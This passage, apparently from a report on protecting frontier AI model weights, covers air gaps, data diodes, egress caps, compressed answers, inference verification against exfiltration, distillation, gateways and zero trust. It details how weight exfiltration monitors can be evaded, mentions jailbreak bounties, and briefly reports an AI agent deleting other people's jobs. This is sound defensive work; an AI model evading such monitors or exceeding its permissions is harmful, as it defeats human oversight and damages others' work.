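RAND divides the system into strictly separate partitions, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically get the others. It combines these with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Ordinary network connections carry traffic both ways, because even a download involves messages back to the sender, and an intruder can use the return traffic to explore and control a system. In a common diode design, a light source at one end of an optical fibre shines on a detector at the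 other. The detector's end has no light source, so no software can make it send data back through the fibre.

Formally verified protocols govern what passes between the partitions. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. A proof can cover every possible message, including those that testers didn't think to try, but it only establishes the properties in the specification. Proofs are much easier for small systems, which is one reason RAND calls for minimal, purpose-built features from the initial concept to the circuits.

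*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a consultant, shows how designers might arrive at such a building. Comer and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps in a data centre's work, and removed every step and feature it could do without. They ended up with a custom facility that has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site. Its service is intermittent, and its users must tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". This criticism also applies to the SL5 draft, which is a list of additions to a general catalogue.

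RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for most purposes. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and judges that builders could start now with proven technology. This is compatible with Nevo's earlier statement that no existing facility or plan could both fully use frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, because RAND's centres give up full use. Fixed software would be particularly awkward for an ordinary AI company, whose engineers regularly change their inference programs to reduce costs and repair flaws.

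### How an answer gets out

Suppose a researcher on the SL5 Network asks a covered model to plan an experiment. The model writes its answer inside the weight enclave. Software there can shorten the output, for instance by removing the reasoning before the final answer, and the rest crosses the capped link to the outer network. The researcher reads it at a terminal in a Red Zone, and no network can carry it further. If the weights are much larger than the answers people need, the cap slows the theft of the weights even when nobody has noticed it. The draft does not yet specify the size of the cap.

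RAND's centres have to serve people outside the isolated part. A diode passes data in only one direction, so a centre that receives questions and sends answers through diodes needs at least one for each. Someone who breaks into the machine that receives the answers then can't send commands back along that path. But the outgoing diode would carry stolen weights as readily as answers, so the protocol must also restrict what may leave, which makes the protocol's proof especially important.

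| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's inference centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main use | Automated research inside a laboratory | Running finished models in areas such as national security |
| Software beside the weights | New code, after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Way out for an answer | A capped link to the isolated network | One-way links and formally verified protocols |
| Who can use the answer | People and programs on the isolated network | Outside users who can accept limited connections |

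A patient attacker could still hide a little stolen data in ordinary-looking answers. Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for this and use the cap to limit the damage if the monitoring fails. A diode limits that damage only if its owner also restricts its speed.

### Whether isolation is worth the cost

The main reason to isolate a system is that some attackers can defeat every control short of isolation without being noticed. The AI policy think tank IAPS reports in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that Chinese state-sponsored groups have entered critical US networks and remained undetected for months or even years. Firewalls and access rules run on software in which such groups can find flaws, and monitoring helps only if it detects them. A laboratory that expects such attackers needs some defences that keep working after the others have failed unnoticed.

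Isolation also helps protect against sabotage, which a rival might attempt even if its own models are equally good and it has no need to steal any. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do most AI research, progress could become so rapid that a laboratory that lost weeks to sabotage might never catch up. Rivals would then have a strong incentive to damage each other's models, perhaps in subtle ways that take a long time to discover. An air gap blocks attacks over an outside network, the easiest route, but a rival could still use a bribed employee, a compromised supplier or poisoned data.

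However, complete isolation would be very expensive and would slow research. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars and wants the government to own them. He doubts that companies will pay, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and can't risk falling behind competitors who spend less on security. Thiergart expects that separating teams as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. A laboratory that accepted the expense and delay alone could lose its lead to a less careful rival, which would then hold the world's most valuable weights under weaker security.

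Customers would lose the most from complete isolation. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open research problem whether inference could continue at all under SL5. RAND's design shows that it can for a few users who accept its restrictions. Some of those users want isolation for their own reasons. In *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI systems over cloud-based models because of security and privacy concerns. But a customer who runs a model behind its own air gap needs a copy of the weights there, so protecting the customer's questions this way can leave the model's owner with less control over the model.

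AI labs can reduce the burden of isolation by preparing for it before they adopt it. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress, and IAPS adds that building security features in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, suggests that the security team have engineers try an early version of a more restricted way to use the weights and collect their complaints. The engineers then go back to their old methods while the team improves it. If the team waited for a crisis, the engineers would have to use whatever it could produce in a hurry.

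This is good advice, but isolation can't undo an earlier theft of model weights. Nevo suggests that pilot facilities could serve as emergency homes for models found to be critical only after training, but by then the weights may have spent months on connected machines. A laboratory that expects its next model to need an air gap should have one before training starts.

The isolated area might eventually shrink from a building to a tamper-proof hardware module, which could protect the weights inside an otherwise ordinary data centre, but someone would have to develop it first. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked such a module eighth in importance among possible projects.

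### What the laboratory should isolate

A system belongs behind an air gap if a leading state would prioritize attacking it, a successful attack would do harm that is hard to reverse, and the system can do its work without outside connections. The laboratory must also consider where else the same information exists. Air-gapping one copy of a model's weights does little to keep them secret if other copies are easier to reach, as they are for the model the laboratory now sells.

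| System | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next model and its checkpoints | Isolate until release | Nobody outside needs it yet, and no less secure copy exists |
| A model used only for internal research | Isolate permanently | It has no customers to lose |
| Old checkpoints and retired models | Keep on encrypted drives in a vault, or delete | Staff rarely need them |
| A reference copy of the released weights | Keep offline | Staff can compare the working copies with it to detect tampering |
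| The released model at ten sites | Leave connected | The public has to reach it |
| Research methods | Isolate the code for the next model | Complete protection would restrict everyone who knows the methods |
| Users' data, email and office software | Leave outside | They have no use in training the isolated model |

The laboratory would train its next model in one of its own four buildings, even if limited power there meant a smaller training run. A small group of its 300 specialists would move to the isolated network. The rest would keep working on released models, where they could still code interactively. Until the new model went on sale, the air gap would protect a model stronger than anything the laboratory sells and give staff time to test what it can do. Once it was on sale, the laboratory would copy it to the public sites, and the air gap would no longer keep it secret.

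Research methods are harder to isolate because people carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that protecting these methods from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They leave each organisation to weigh a method's value and potential for misuse against the drawbacks of these measures. The laboratory can isolate the next model's code with little extra effort, since the code has to be on the isolated network anyway, but it would need a much stronger reason to stop 300 people from travelling or working at home.

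These measures would remove the route that the attacker with the false invoice took from an office laptop to the checkpoints. They would not bring the laboratory to SL5, because it would lack government vetting and its accelerators might lack some of the hardware protections the draft requires.

The released model has to stay connected to its gateways, but at each of the ten sites the laboratory can still put the weights in a small enclave, keep the gateway outside it, and limit how much data leaves.

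## Serving the public without losing the model

The owner of a public model can't block its answers without ending the service. An intruder who takes over a server that runs the model could try to send the weights out through those answers, disguised as ordinary replies. The invented laboratory can cut most of the server's other links or restrict them to very little data, because an inference server has little else to send. For the answers, the laboratory has to limit how much text leaves and check that it is genuine.

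### How an egress limit slows a theft

Text is tiny compared with a model. If an average answer takes up 2 KB, the laboratory's 1,000 GB of weights are as large as 500 million answers. An egress limit takes advantage of this difference. A device outside the server counts the data going out and blocks anything above a daily cap, so even an intruder with complete control of the server can't send more than the cap allows. The time needed to steal the weights is

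T = W / (f × B)

where W is the size of the weights, B is the daily cap, and f is the share of the output that a thief can use without anyone noticing. For the laboratory this gives:

- 1.25 days for a thief who controls all ten sites and uses their entire output of 800 GB a day
- 12.5 days for a thief who controls one site with a cap of 80 GB a day and uses all of it
- 1,250 days, or nearly three and a half years, for a thief who controls one such site and can use only 1% of its output.

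The first thief would have to replace every answer on the service with stolen data for 30 hours, and customers would complain within minutes. But noticing a theft only helps if someone can respond before it finishes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts that are too fast for people to stop, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model may be out of date before they finish. A cap gives the security team time to respond if something alerts them.

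The cap has to leave room for busy days, and a thief can use that room too. If a site normally sends 80 GB a day and the laboratory sets the cap at 120 GB, a thief can copy out the spare 40 GB each day without disrupting customers and will have the weights in 25 days. A better cap allows short bursts but keeps each day's total close to normal demand.

In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He wrote that they are relatively simple to enforce, because a counter on a cable only has to measure how much data passes through. A cautious owner could run every cable through a single entrance, split the light in the outgoing fibre so that several independently built counters measure it, and choose a cable that is physically too slow to carry the weights out quickly. The SL5 draft puts similar hardware at the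 edge of its weight enclaves.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits around the systems that hold its model weights. Its fuller report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes this control as experimental, unlike most of the 100 or so others the company had added, which followed established practice. Unusual bandwidth use can prompt Anthropic's security systems to block the traffic. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, which implies that the first limits were not that low. A side benefit was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

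A thief could also reduce W by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that an attacker could do so by a factor of 16 to 100. The laboratory's 1,250 days would then fall to between 12.5 and 78, so the laboratory shouldn't rely on the uncompressed figure when it sets a cap.

### Making the answers smaller

The laboratory can't set the cap below what its customers need, but it can send them the same answers in fewer bytes. Greenblatt proposed an inner data centre that holds the strong model and an outer one that deals with customers. Both hold a copy of the same weaker model, which the company can afford to lose. A request passes through them as follows:

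1. The outer data centre sends the customer's question inward with an identifying number.
2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer, using the weaker model's predictions of each next token.
4. The outer data centre makes the same predictions with its own copy of the weaker model, restores the full text and sends it to the customer.

The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses few bits for tokens that are easy to predict. A token to which the weaker model assigned probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 90% therefore takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Without compression, every token takes about 17 bits. The inner data centre also sends less data by withholding rejected drafts and any reasoning that the customer doesn't need to see.

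Greenblatt hoped that the total lifetime output of a company's best model might be smaller than its weights, in which case no thief could get the weights out through the answers. He imagined a future model with 100,000 GB of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the eight billion books would come to about 10,000 GB. Experiments that Fabien Roger ran for the proposal got below 1 bit per token with small models, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, thought there was a 25% chance that the scheme could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

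The hypothetical laboratory is far from his best case. It outputs 800 GB a day, or 292,000 GB a year, which is 292 times the size of its model weights.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used arithmetic coding with a general-purpose model to compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Small add-ons trained on particular subjects brought this down to 9%, or 10% when software had to choose the add-on from the question alone. On mathematics and programming problems, asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it reduced the size to about 3% of the original, though the customer then gets different wording.

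The third method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Anthropic's Haiku, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own draft. A larger model, Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises the draft. The inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so only Opus's ten answers have to leave. Those answers take up ten bits, between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full response.

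The table applies these ratios to the laboratory. It assumes that the thief uses the entire output and doesn't compress the weights.

| Form of the answers | Daily output of one site | Time to steal the weights from one site | Time using all ten sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 80 GB | 12.5 days | 1.25 days |
| Exact compression to 10% | 8 GB | 125 days | 12.5 days |
| Brief rewriting, to 3% | 2.4 GB | 417 days | 42 days |
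| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.05 to 0.32 GB | 9 to 57 years | 10 months to 6 years |

The bottom row is not yet a realistic option. Of the problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right, Haiku solved 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones after asking Opus the ten questions, but the 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. Rinberg and colleagues also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, and it did nearly as well. On a test of basic programming, Haiku solved 36.4% of these problems alone and 37.9% with Opus's help. On competition mathematics, it did better alone. Most of the gain therefore came from Haiku checking its own work, and the ten bits conveyed little of what Opus knew. Opus also had access to the correct solution during these tests, which it wouldn't have when serving customers. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, a forum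 post about the research, says the method is not ready for production.

Exact compression is closer to practical use, but both copies of the weaker model have to calculate identical probabilities. Different chips, and even different numbers of simultaneous requests, change the order in which a computer adds long lists of numbers. This changes the rounding, and one small difference between the copies can garble the rest of an answer.

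### Checking that the answers are genuine

The same rounding differences limit a second defence, which reduces f, the share of the output that a thief can use. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random. A starting value called a seed determines the random numbers, so running the same model on the same question with the same seed should give the same answer. A server that hides data in its answers has to depart from the expected tokens, which a second run can reveal. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens.

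In this design, the machine that receives customers' requests logs each question, answer and seed. A separate verification server checks a random sample from the log against a trusted copy of the model. This server can be behind an air gap because no customers are waiting on it. It reads each question and answer together in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position and uses the chips more efficiently than generating the answer again. It then scores each token by how likely it is that rounding alone could explain the choice, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

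Checking a small random sample of answers is enough to detect a large theft. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on four open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They calculated the most information that anyone could send using only tokens that the check would accept, whatever the attacker's strategy. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, with false alarms on about 0.01% of honest tokens. With f at 0.5%, a thief at one of the laboratory's sites would need 2,500 days to steal the model, and a thief at all ten would need 250.

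These gains don't multiply with the gains from compression. Half a percent of 17 bits is about 0.085 bits per token, and a thief limited to that rate needs 2,500 days whether or not the answers are compressed to a tenth of their size. The cap and the check are still worth having together because they fail in different circumstances. The cap works no matter what software the intruder controls, while the check works only if the verification server is trustworthy, the intruder can't alter the log or predict the sample, and no data escapes by another route, such as the timing of messages.

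One of the laboratory's sites produces about 40 billion tokens a day, so checking them all with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would flag about four million honest ones. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an alarm that sounds at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. Over 250 answers, the alarm went off for at least 98% of honest streams and completely missed the simpler of two simulated attacks. The comparison is a little harsh, since the 2025 paper deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, but the 200-fold slowdown in that paper depends on solving that problem.

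Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues solve it with a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the system multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above a set size and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a stake that the system fixes before it sees the answer. Suspicious answers raise the score and ordinary ones lower it. On honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, so by a theorem called Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The system averages seven such scores, one for each size of mismatch, and sounds the alarm at 200. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the system runs. The guarantee lapses if customers start asking different kinds of questions or engineers change the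 software, and the laboratory then has to estimate q again.

The new method caught every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. It did worse against an intruder who knew the seed and leaked data very slowly. On one of the four models, it caught none of these attacks within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, an intruder at one of the laboratory's sites would need 18 years to steal the weights, but only about 17 answers of 500 tokens each to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Neither a cap nor a check protects keys and other small secrets well, so the laboratory should keep them off its inference servers.

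### When traffic grows

A cap has to rise with demand, and T falls as B rises. If the laboratory's traffic grew tenfold, a theft would take 125 days instead of 1,250. If traffic doubled every year, a theft that began today would take about 640 days.

Real traffic may have grown faster than that. A commenter on *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* noted that Google went from processing about 500 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 to about a quadrillion in July. The commenter guessed that by 2026 a large company's data centre sent out 1 to 10 TB of text a day, and that model weights were also between 1 and 10 TB. This estimate assumes that a tenth of the tokens are output and that the company has ten data centres, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. If it is roughly right, a cap by itself delays a thief at one data centre by about a day.

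The objection is therefore correct about a single cap for a growing site, but the laboratory can also cap each group of accelerators that runs one copy of the model. Suppose that a site sending 80 GB a day runs 40 copies. Each copy needs to send only 2 GB a day, so a thief who controls one copy needs 500 days to steal the model. When demand grows, the laboratory adds copies and keeps the cap on each one the same. This works well against an intruder who has access to one machine, but much less well against one who finds a flaw in software that all the copies share.

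Caps also work less well for models that produce a lot of text for their size. Greenblatt expected cheap, popular models to produce far more for their size than a company's best model does. Images and audio are a bigger problem because they take up much more space than text. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) suggests compressing images and audio with weak models. Its main proposal is a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter takes little compute and would catch weights sent as gibberish, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that a capable attacker can write text that looks natural enough to pass.

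### Distillation through ordinary questions

Egress limits don't stop distillation, because someone can train another model on ordinary answers. Checking the answers against a second run doesn't help either, because they are exactly what the laboratory intended to send. The resulting imitation is worth less than the weights, but the distiller can get it without breaking in.

Distillation involves a small amount of data. According to Just Security, Anthropic identified distillation campaigns against Claude by three Chinese companies, and the largest, by MiniMax, involved more than 13 million exchanges. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, the answers totaled about 26 GB, which the hypothetical laboratory sends out in less than an hour.

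In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that DeepSeek used the results to train its R1 and V3 models. The White House made a similar accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

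TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations made earlier in the year and said Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property very seriously. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique during talks that July.

This is true of the technique, and the agencies themselves call distillation legitimate and useful. AI companies often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The agencies object because the six companies allegedly evaded bans and broke the terms of use to get the answers. Defending the technique doesn't address that allegation. It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it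 one factor among several.

To detect distillation, a company can verify its customers' identities, search for accounts that share payment details or act in coordination, and look for large sets of questions that cover a subject systematically. Each method has an obvious countermeasure. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests to hide the pattern. If 20,000 accounts shared 13 million requests equally, each would send 650, or about seven a day for three months. Many honest customers send more than that, so a per-account limit high enough for them would not catch these accounts.

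The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe other ways distillers get around the controls. Some requests arrive through cloud companies or intermediaries that strip out information about the user, and others through premium subscriptions that teams of developers share. If a company blocks one route, the distillers' software automatically switches to another. The distillers also test the quality of the answers, so a company that gives suspected distillers worse ones may not fool them for long.

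Revealing less in each answer may be more effective. The agencies' list of tactics includes extracting a model's reasoning, which is more useful for training another model than the final answer alone. Keeping the reasoning inside the data centre, as Greenblatt suggests, would make this harder and save bandwidth, but honest customers would lose a way to check how the model reached its conclusion.

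Detection can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a laboratory that sells its model's answers to millions of people will sell some to competitors. It should assume that competitors can imitate whatever its public model does, and keep the abilities it most wants to protect out of that model.

### The gateway

The gateway is the best place to enforce most of these rules, because every request and answer passes through it. The laboratory's gateway looks up the account behind each key and checks which models that account may use before passing the request to an inference server inside the weight enclave. It also limits each customer's use and filters both requests and answers. The gateway should write the log of questions, answers and seeds itself, since an intruder on the inference server could otherwise falsify the records that the verification server relies on.

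Rate limits also protect the service from overload. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can flood a data centre with inputs that take an unusual amount of computing to answer. Limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent this if each one takes a lot of computing, so the laboratory should also limit tokens and computing time.

Anthropic built filters of this kind by listing prohibited uses, acceptable but borderline uses, and clearly harmless uses. It had a model write examples of each and trained classifiers on them. The classifiers check questions and answers as they pass and can stop an answer partway through. When Anthropic introduced them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring programs examine conversations afterwards, more thoroughly but too late to prevent the harm. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which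 are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past all the safeguards. These outsiders and other testers found a few that might have worked, and the company says it fixed them.

Filters have two drawbacks for honest customers. They block some legitimate questions, which Anthropic accepts as inevitable. They also work best alongside detailed logs of everything customers have typed, and an intruder who can't get the weights may steal the logs instead. The laboratory should therefore encrypt the logs, delete them on a schedule and keep them off the gateway machines.

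### Access graded by what a model can do

A company can match its rules to each model's abilities. Applying the strictest rules to every model would annoy customers for little benefit, since a weak model can't do much harm. The company can restrict who may use a model, or open it to everyone and restrict what they may do with it.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model instead (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

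The case for the first step is that a model that can break into software helps both attackers and defenders, so the people who maintain the software need time to repair it before criminals get the model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, partly supports this. It found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A delay is more useful against attackers who already know of a flaw and need help exploiting it than against those still searching for one.

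Restricted release also strengthens the other defences in this section. Suppose the laboratory offers its next model to 100 vetted organisations from one of its own sites, and together they use 8 GB of output a day. If output were capped at that level, a thief would need 125 days to extract the model, even if they used every byte and nobody checked the answers. Distillation becomes harder too, because an attacker can't easily hide 20,000 false accounts among 100 known customers.

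Rinberg and colleagues extend this idea in their compression paper, suggesting that a company's strongest model could send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which would write the replies customers see. Stronger models would have tighter caps. They add that this may add no benefit if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous, since the weaker model would then need the same protection.

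Vetting users doesn't help if someone else gets hold of their key. The labelling contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April 2026 were not approved users. Restricted access needs the same checks on each request as public access, and probably closer monitoring, because a single stolen key is worth more.

The main objection to restricted release is that it excludes people who also have systems to defend. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules for lifting some of its filters, for example, an organisation needed an existing relationship with the company, proof that it was legitimate, basic security and a record of following the usage policy. These are sensible ways to judge trustworthiness, but they favour large, established customers. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software, a new security company or a hospital in a poor country might meet none of them. Attackers would still target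 their systems, which they would have to defend without the best tool available. The company choosing the users also has a commercial interest in pleasing its biggest customers.

Sending risky requests to a weaker model shuts out fewer people, since anyone can use the strong model for most purposes. It still hinders people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, such as security researchers and biologists. Exemptions for vetted users help some of them, though Anthropic keeps monitoring exempt users and can switch their filters back on. This approach relies on the filters much more heavily than restricted release does, because anyone who gets past them can use the strong model's full capabilities.

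If a model has a large new ability to do harm, the laboratory should restrict its release at first and announce an end date along with the restriction. Anthropic released a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview about two months after the preview. During the restricted period, the laboratory could test its filters on real requests from people it can identify, which is safer than testing them on the public. It should also reserve some places for small organisations and volunteers, and judge them by the systems they look after rather than how much they spend.

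## Checking every request with zero trust

The public gateway checks a customer's key on every request. Inside a traditional perimeter, the laboratory's own staff and programs face fewer checks than its customers do, although they have much more direct access to the model weights. Under zero trust, the laboratory also checks internal requests, whether they come from an engineer's laptop or a training job.

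### Origins

Rose and colleagues trace zero trust to a US Defense Department strategy called "black core", which secured individual transactions instead of the network's perimeter, and to the Jericho Forum, which publicised the weaknesses of large perimeters in 2004. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) argued that security teams should stop dividing networks into trusted and untrusted and treat them all as untrusted. He wanted teams to secure every resource no matter where a request comes from, give people only the access their work requires, and inspect and log all traffic.

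His main example was Philip Cummings, a help desk worker at a company that supplied software to American credit bureaus. He had access to the clients' passwords, and a criminal syndicate offered him $60 per credit report. He programmed a laptop to download the reports automatically. He left the job in 2000, but the downloads continued until 2002, when one of the bureaus' customers noticed them. By then the group had stolen about 30,000 identities. Apparently nothing tied the passwords to a current employee or a known machine.

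Google built a system on similar principles for its own staff. Ward describes how laptops in Google's buildings joined an "unprivileged" network that reached little more than the Internet and a few basic services. Being in the office therefore gave employees and intruders no special access. The US government later required its agencies to adopt zero trust. The *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*, released in draft in September 2021, gave them until the end of the 2024 fiscal year to meet specific standards. It set a goal of only "early" maturity and projected that the full move would take years.

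Organisations can now buy most of the parts of a zero-trust system. NIST and 24 collaborators built 19 such systems from commercial products. These systems protect ordinary company resources in offices and clouds, such as the laboratory's email and source code, but do not cover the network between its accelerators.

### The components and the evidence they use

Rose and colleagues divide access control among three components. The policy engine grants, refuses or revokes access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing a credential and telling the enforcement point to open or close a connection. Every connection between the requester and the resource has to pass through the enforcement point. The components exchange instructions over a separate network that ordinary machines can't reach directly, which makes it harder for an intruder to send the enforcement point false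 instructions.

The policy engine draws on several kinds of evidence:

- the request itself, including the resource it names and the software that sent it
- records of people and programs, with their roles and permissions
- records of devices, which it compares with each device's current state
- the resource's own requirements, such as a second proof of identity
- reports of new attacks and software flaws.

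The engine can treat these as criteria and refuse any request that fails one of them. Alternatively, it can give each kind of evidence a score *s* and a weight *w*, and grant access if

Σ *wᵢsᵢ* > θ

where θ is the threshold for that resource. Scores adapt to changing conditions more easily than fixed criteria do, but strong evidence of one kind can make up for a failure elsewhere. Suppose identity has a weight of 0.4, the device 0.3, behaviour 0.2 and location 0.1, and the threshold is 0.65. A thief who has stolen an engineer's password and login code, and who imitates her hours and location, scores 0.7 from a completely unknown laptop and gets in. For checkpoints, the laboratory should make identity and device fixed criteria and use scores only to add further restrictions.

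An engine can also evaluate each request alone or compare it with the requester's recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If she opens more than 100, an engine that uses her history can raise an alert, while one that evaluates each request separately would not raise one.

NIST's version of zero trust grants access by session, so it doesn't strictly require a check on every request. It accepts that a user may have proved her identity "sometime recently", but permission to use one resource never carries over automatically to another. Google's system checks authorisation on every request, without making the user sign in each time.

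### An engineer asks to read a checkpoint

One of the laboratory's 300 specialists is investigating why a training run went wrong on day 40 and wants to read the checkpoint from day 39.

1. Her laptop sends a request to the access proxy, the enforcement point in front of the laboratory's internal tools. The request names the checkpoint, the action (reading) and the research machine inside the weight enclave that will load it. The laptop also presents a certificate that identifies it.
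2. The proxy doesn't yet know who she is, so it sends her to the sign-on system. She enters her password and touches a security key, a small device that she carries. The system issues a token that identifies her for the next eight hours.
3. The policy engine confirms that she is assigned to this training run, that her laptop is in the inventory and has current software, and that the research machine is in the enclave and running approved code. She has read two other checkpoints this week, which is normal for her.
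4. The engine approves the request. The policy administrator issues a credential that lets this one machine read this one checkpoint for an hour, and a second enforcement point, in front of the checkpoint store, opens the connection.
5. The research machine loads the weights. The engineer sees graphs and measurements on her laptop, but the weights stay in the enclave.
6. The connection closes when she finishes, when the hour runs out, or when the evidence changes, for instance because she reports her laptop stolen.

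The first three steps closely follow Ward's account of a Google engineer opening a code-review tool, and the rest follow the NIST design. The laboratory chose the time limits itself.

The log records the engineer, the laptop, the checkpoint, the research machine, the engine's decision and the version of the rules it applied. It also records when the connection opened and closed and how much data crossed it. Refused requests go into the same log. The laboratory has to guard the log, because an attacker who reads it can learn which accounts can reach the checkpoints.

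The one-hour limit stops a thief from reusing the credential next week, but it doesn't prevent copying, because a link that carries 400 gigabits per second can move the whole 1,000 GB checkpoint in 20 seconds. Fixing the destination protects the checkpoint more than shortening the time limit would.

### The same request from an attacker

| Check | Thief with her password | Intruder controlling her laptop |
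| --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop's certificate | Missing | Valid |
| Security key | Missing | She has already touched it today |
| Current software | No record of the thief's machine | Passes if the intruder hides well |
| Assigned to the training run | Yes | Yes |
| Normal behaviour | The request never gets this far | Passes if the intruder asks for little |
| Result | Refusal and an alert | Access to one checkpoint from inside the enclave |

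In the false-invoice attack, an administrator's password opened the whole checkpoint store. Under zero trust, a stolen password is useless by itself, and the first attempt to use it alerts the laboratory to the theft. Taking over the laptop of one of the 1,700 employees who never touch the weights no longer helps an attacker much either. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to respond by targeting the accounts that have the access they want, which at the laboratory are those of the 300 specialists.

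The intruder on the engineer's own laptop does much better. The laptop supplies much of the evidence about its own condition, and malware with enough control over the laptop can falsify that evidence. A proof signed by the hardware makes this harder. The laboratory could also require the engineer to touch her security key again for each checkpoint. The intruder would then have to wait for her to make a request and misuse the session she had opened.

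Even then, the intruder can only do what the engineer could do at that moment. This is still serious because it includes running commands on a machine that holds the weights, but the enclave's egress limit slows the theft. Accessing each additional checkpoint requires another request, and a long series of requests would look unusual.

### What a cluster needs

Programs make most of the requests in an AI cluster, and many run for weeks without anyone signing in. Adapting zero trust to these programs takes four main changes.

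The policy engine needs an inventory of every job, dataset and checkpoint, since it can't apply a rule to a file that isn't listed. Google had to combine several device inventories before its system could work. A laboratory's list of checkpoints changes much faster than a device inventory. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 60 days produces 1,440. The program that saves a checkpoint should therefore register it in the same step and give it an owner and a deletion date.

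Each job also needs its own identity and short-lived credentials. Otherwise it runs with all of its owner's permissions, a problem security researchers call ambient authority. A training job needs to read one dataset, write new checkpoints and, after a crash, read the latest one. It has no reason to read another team's checkpoints or delete other people's jobs, as the AI agent did in the Anthropic incident.

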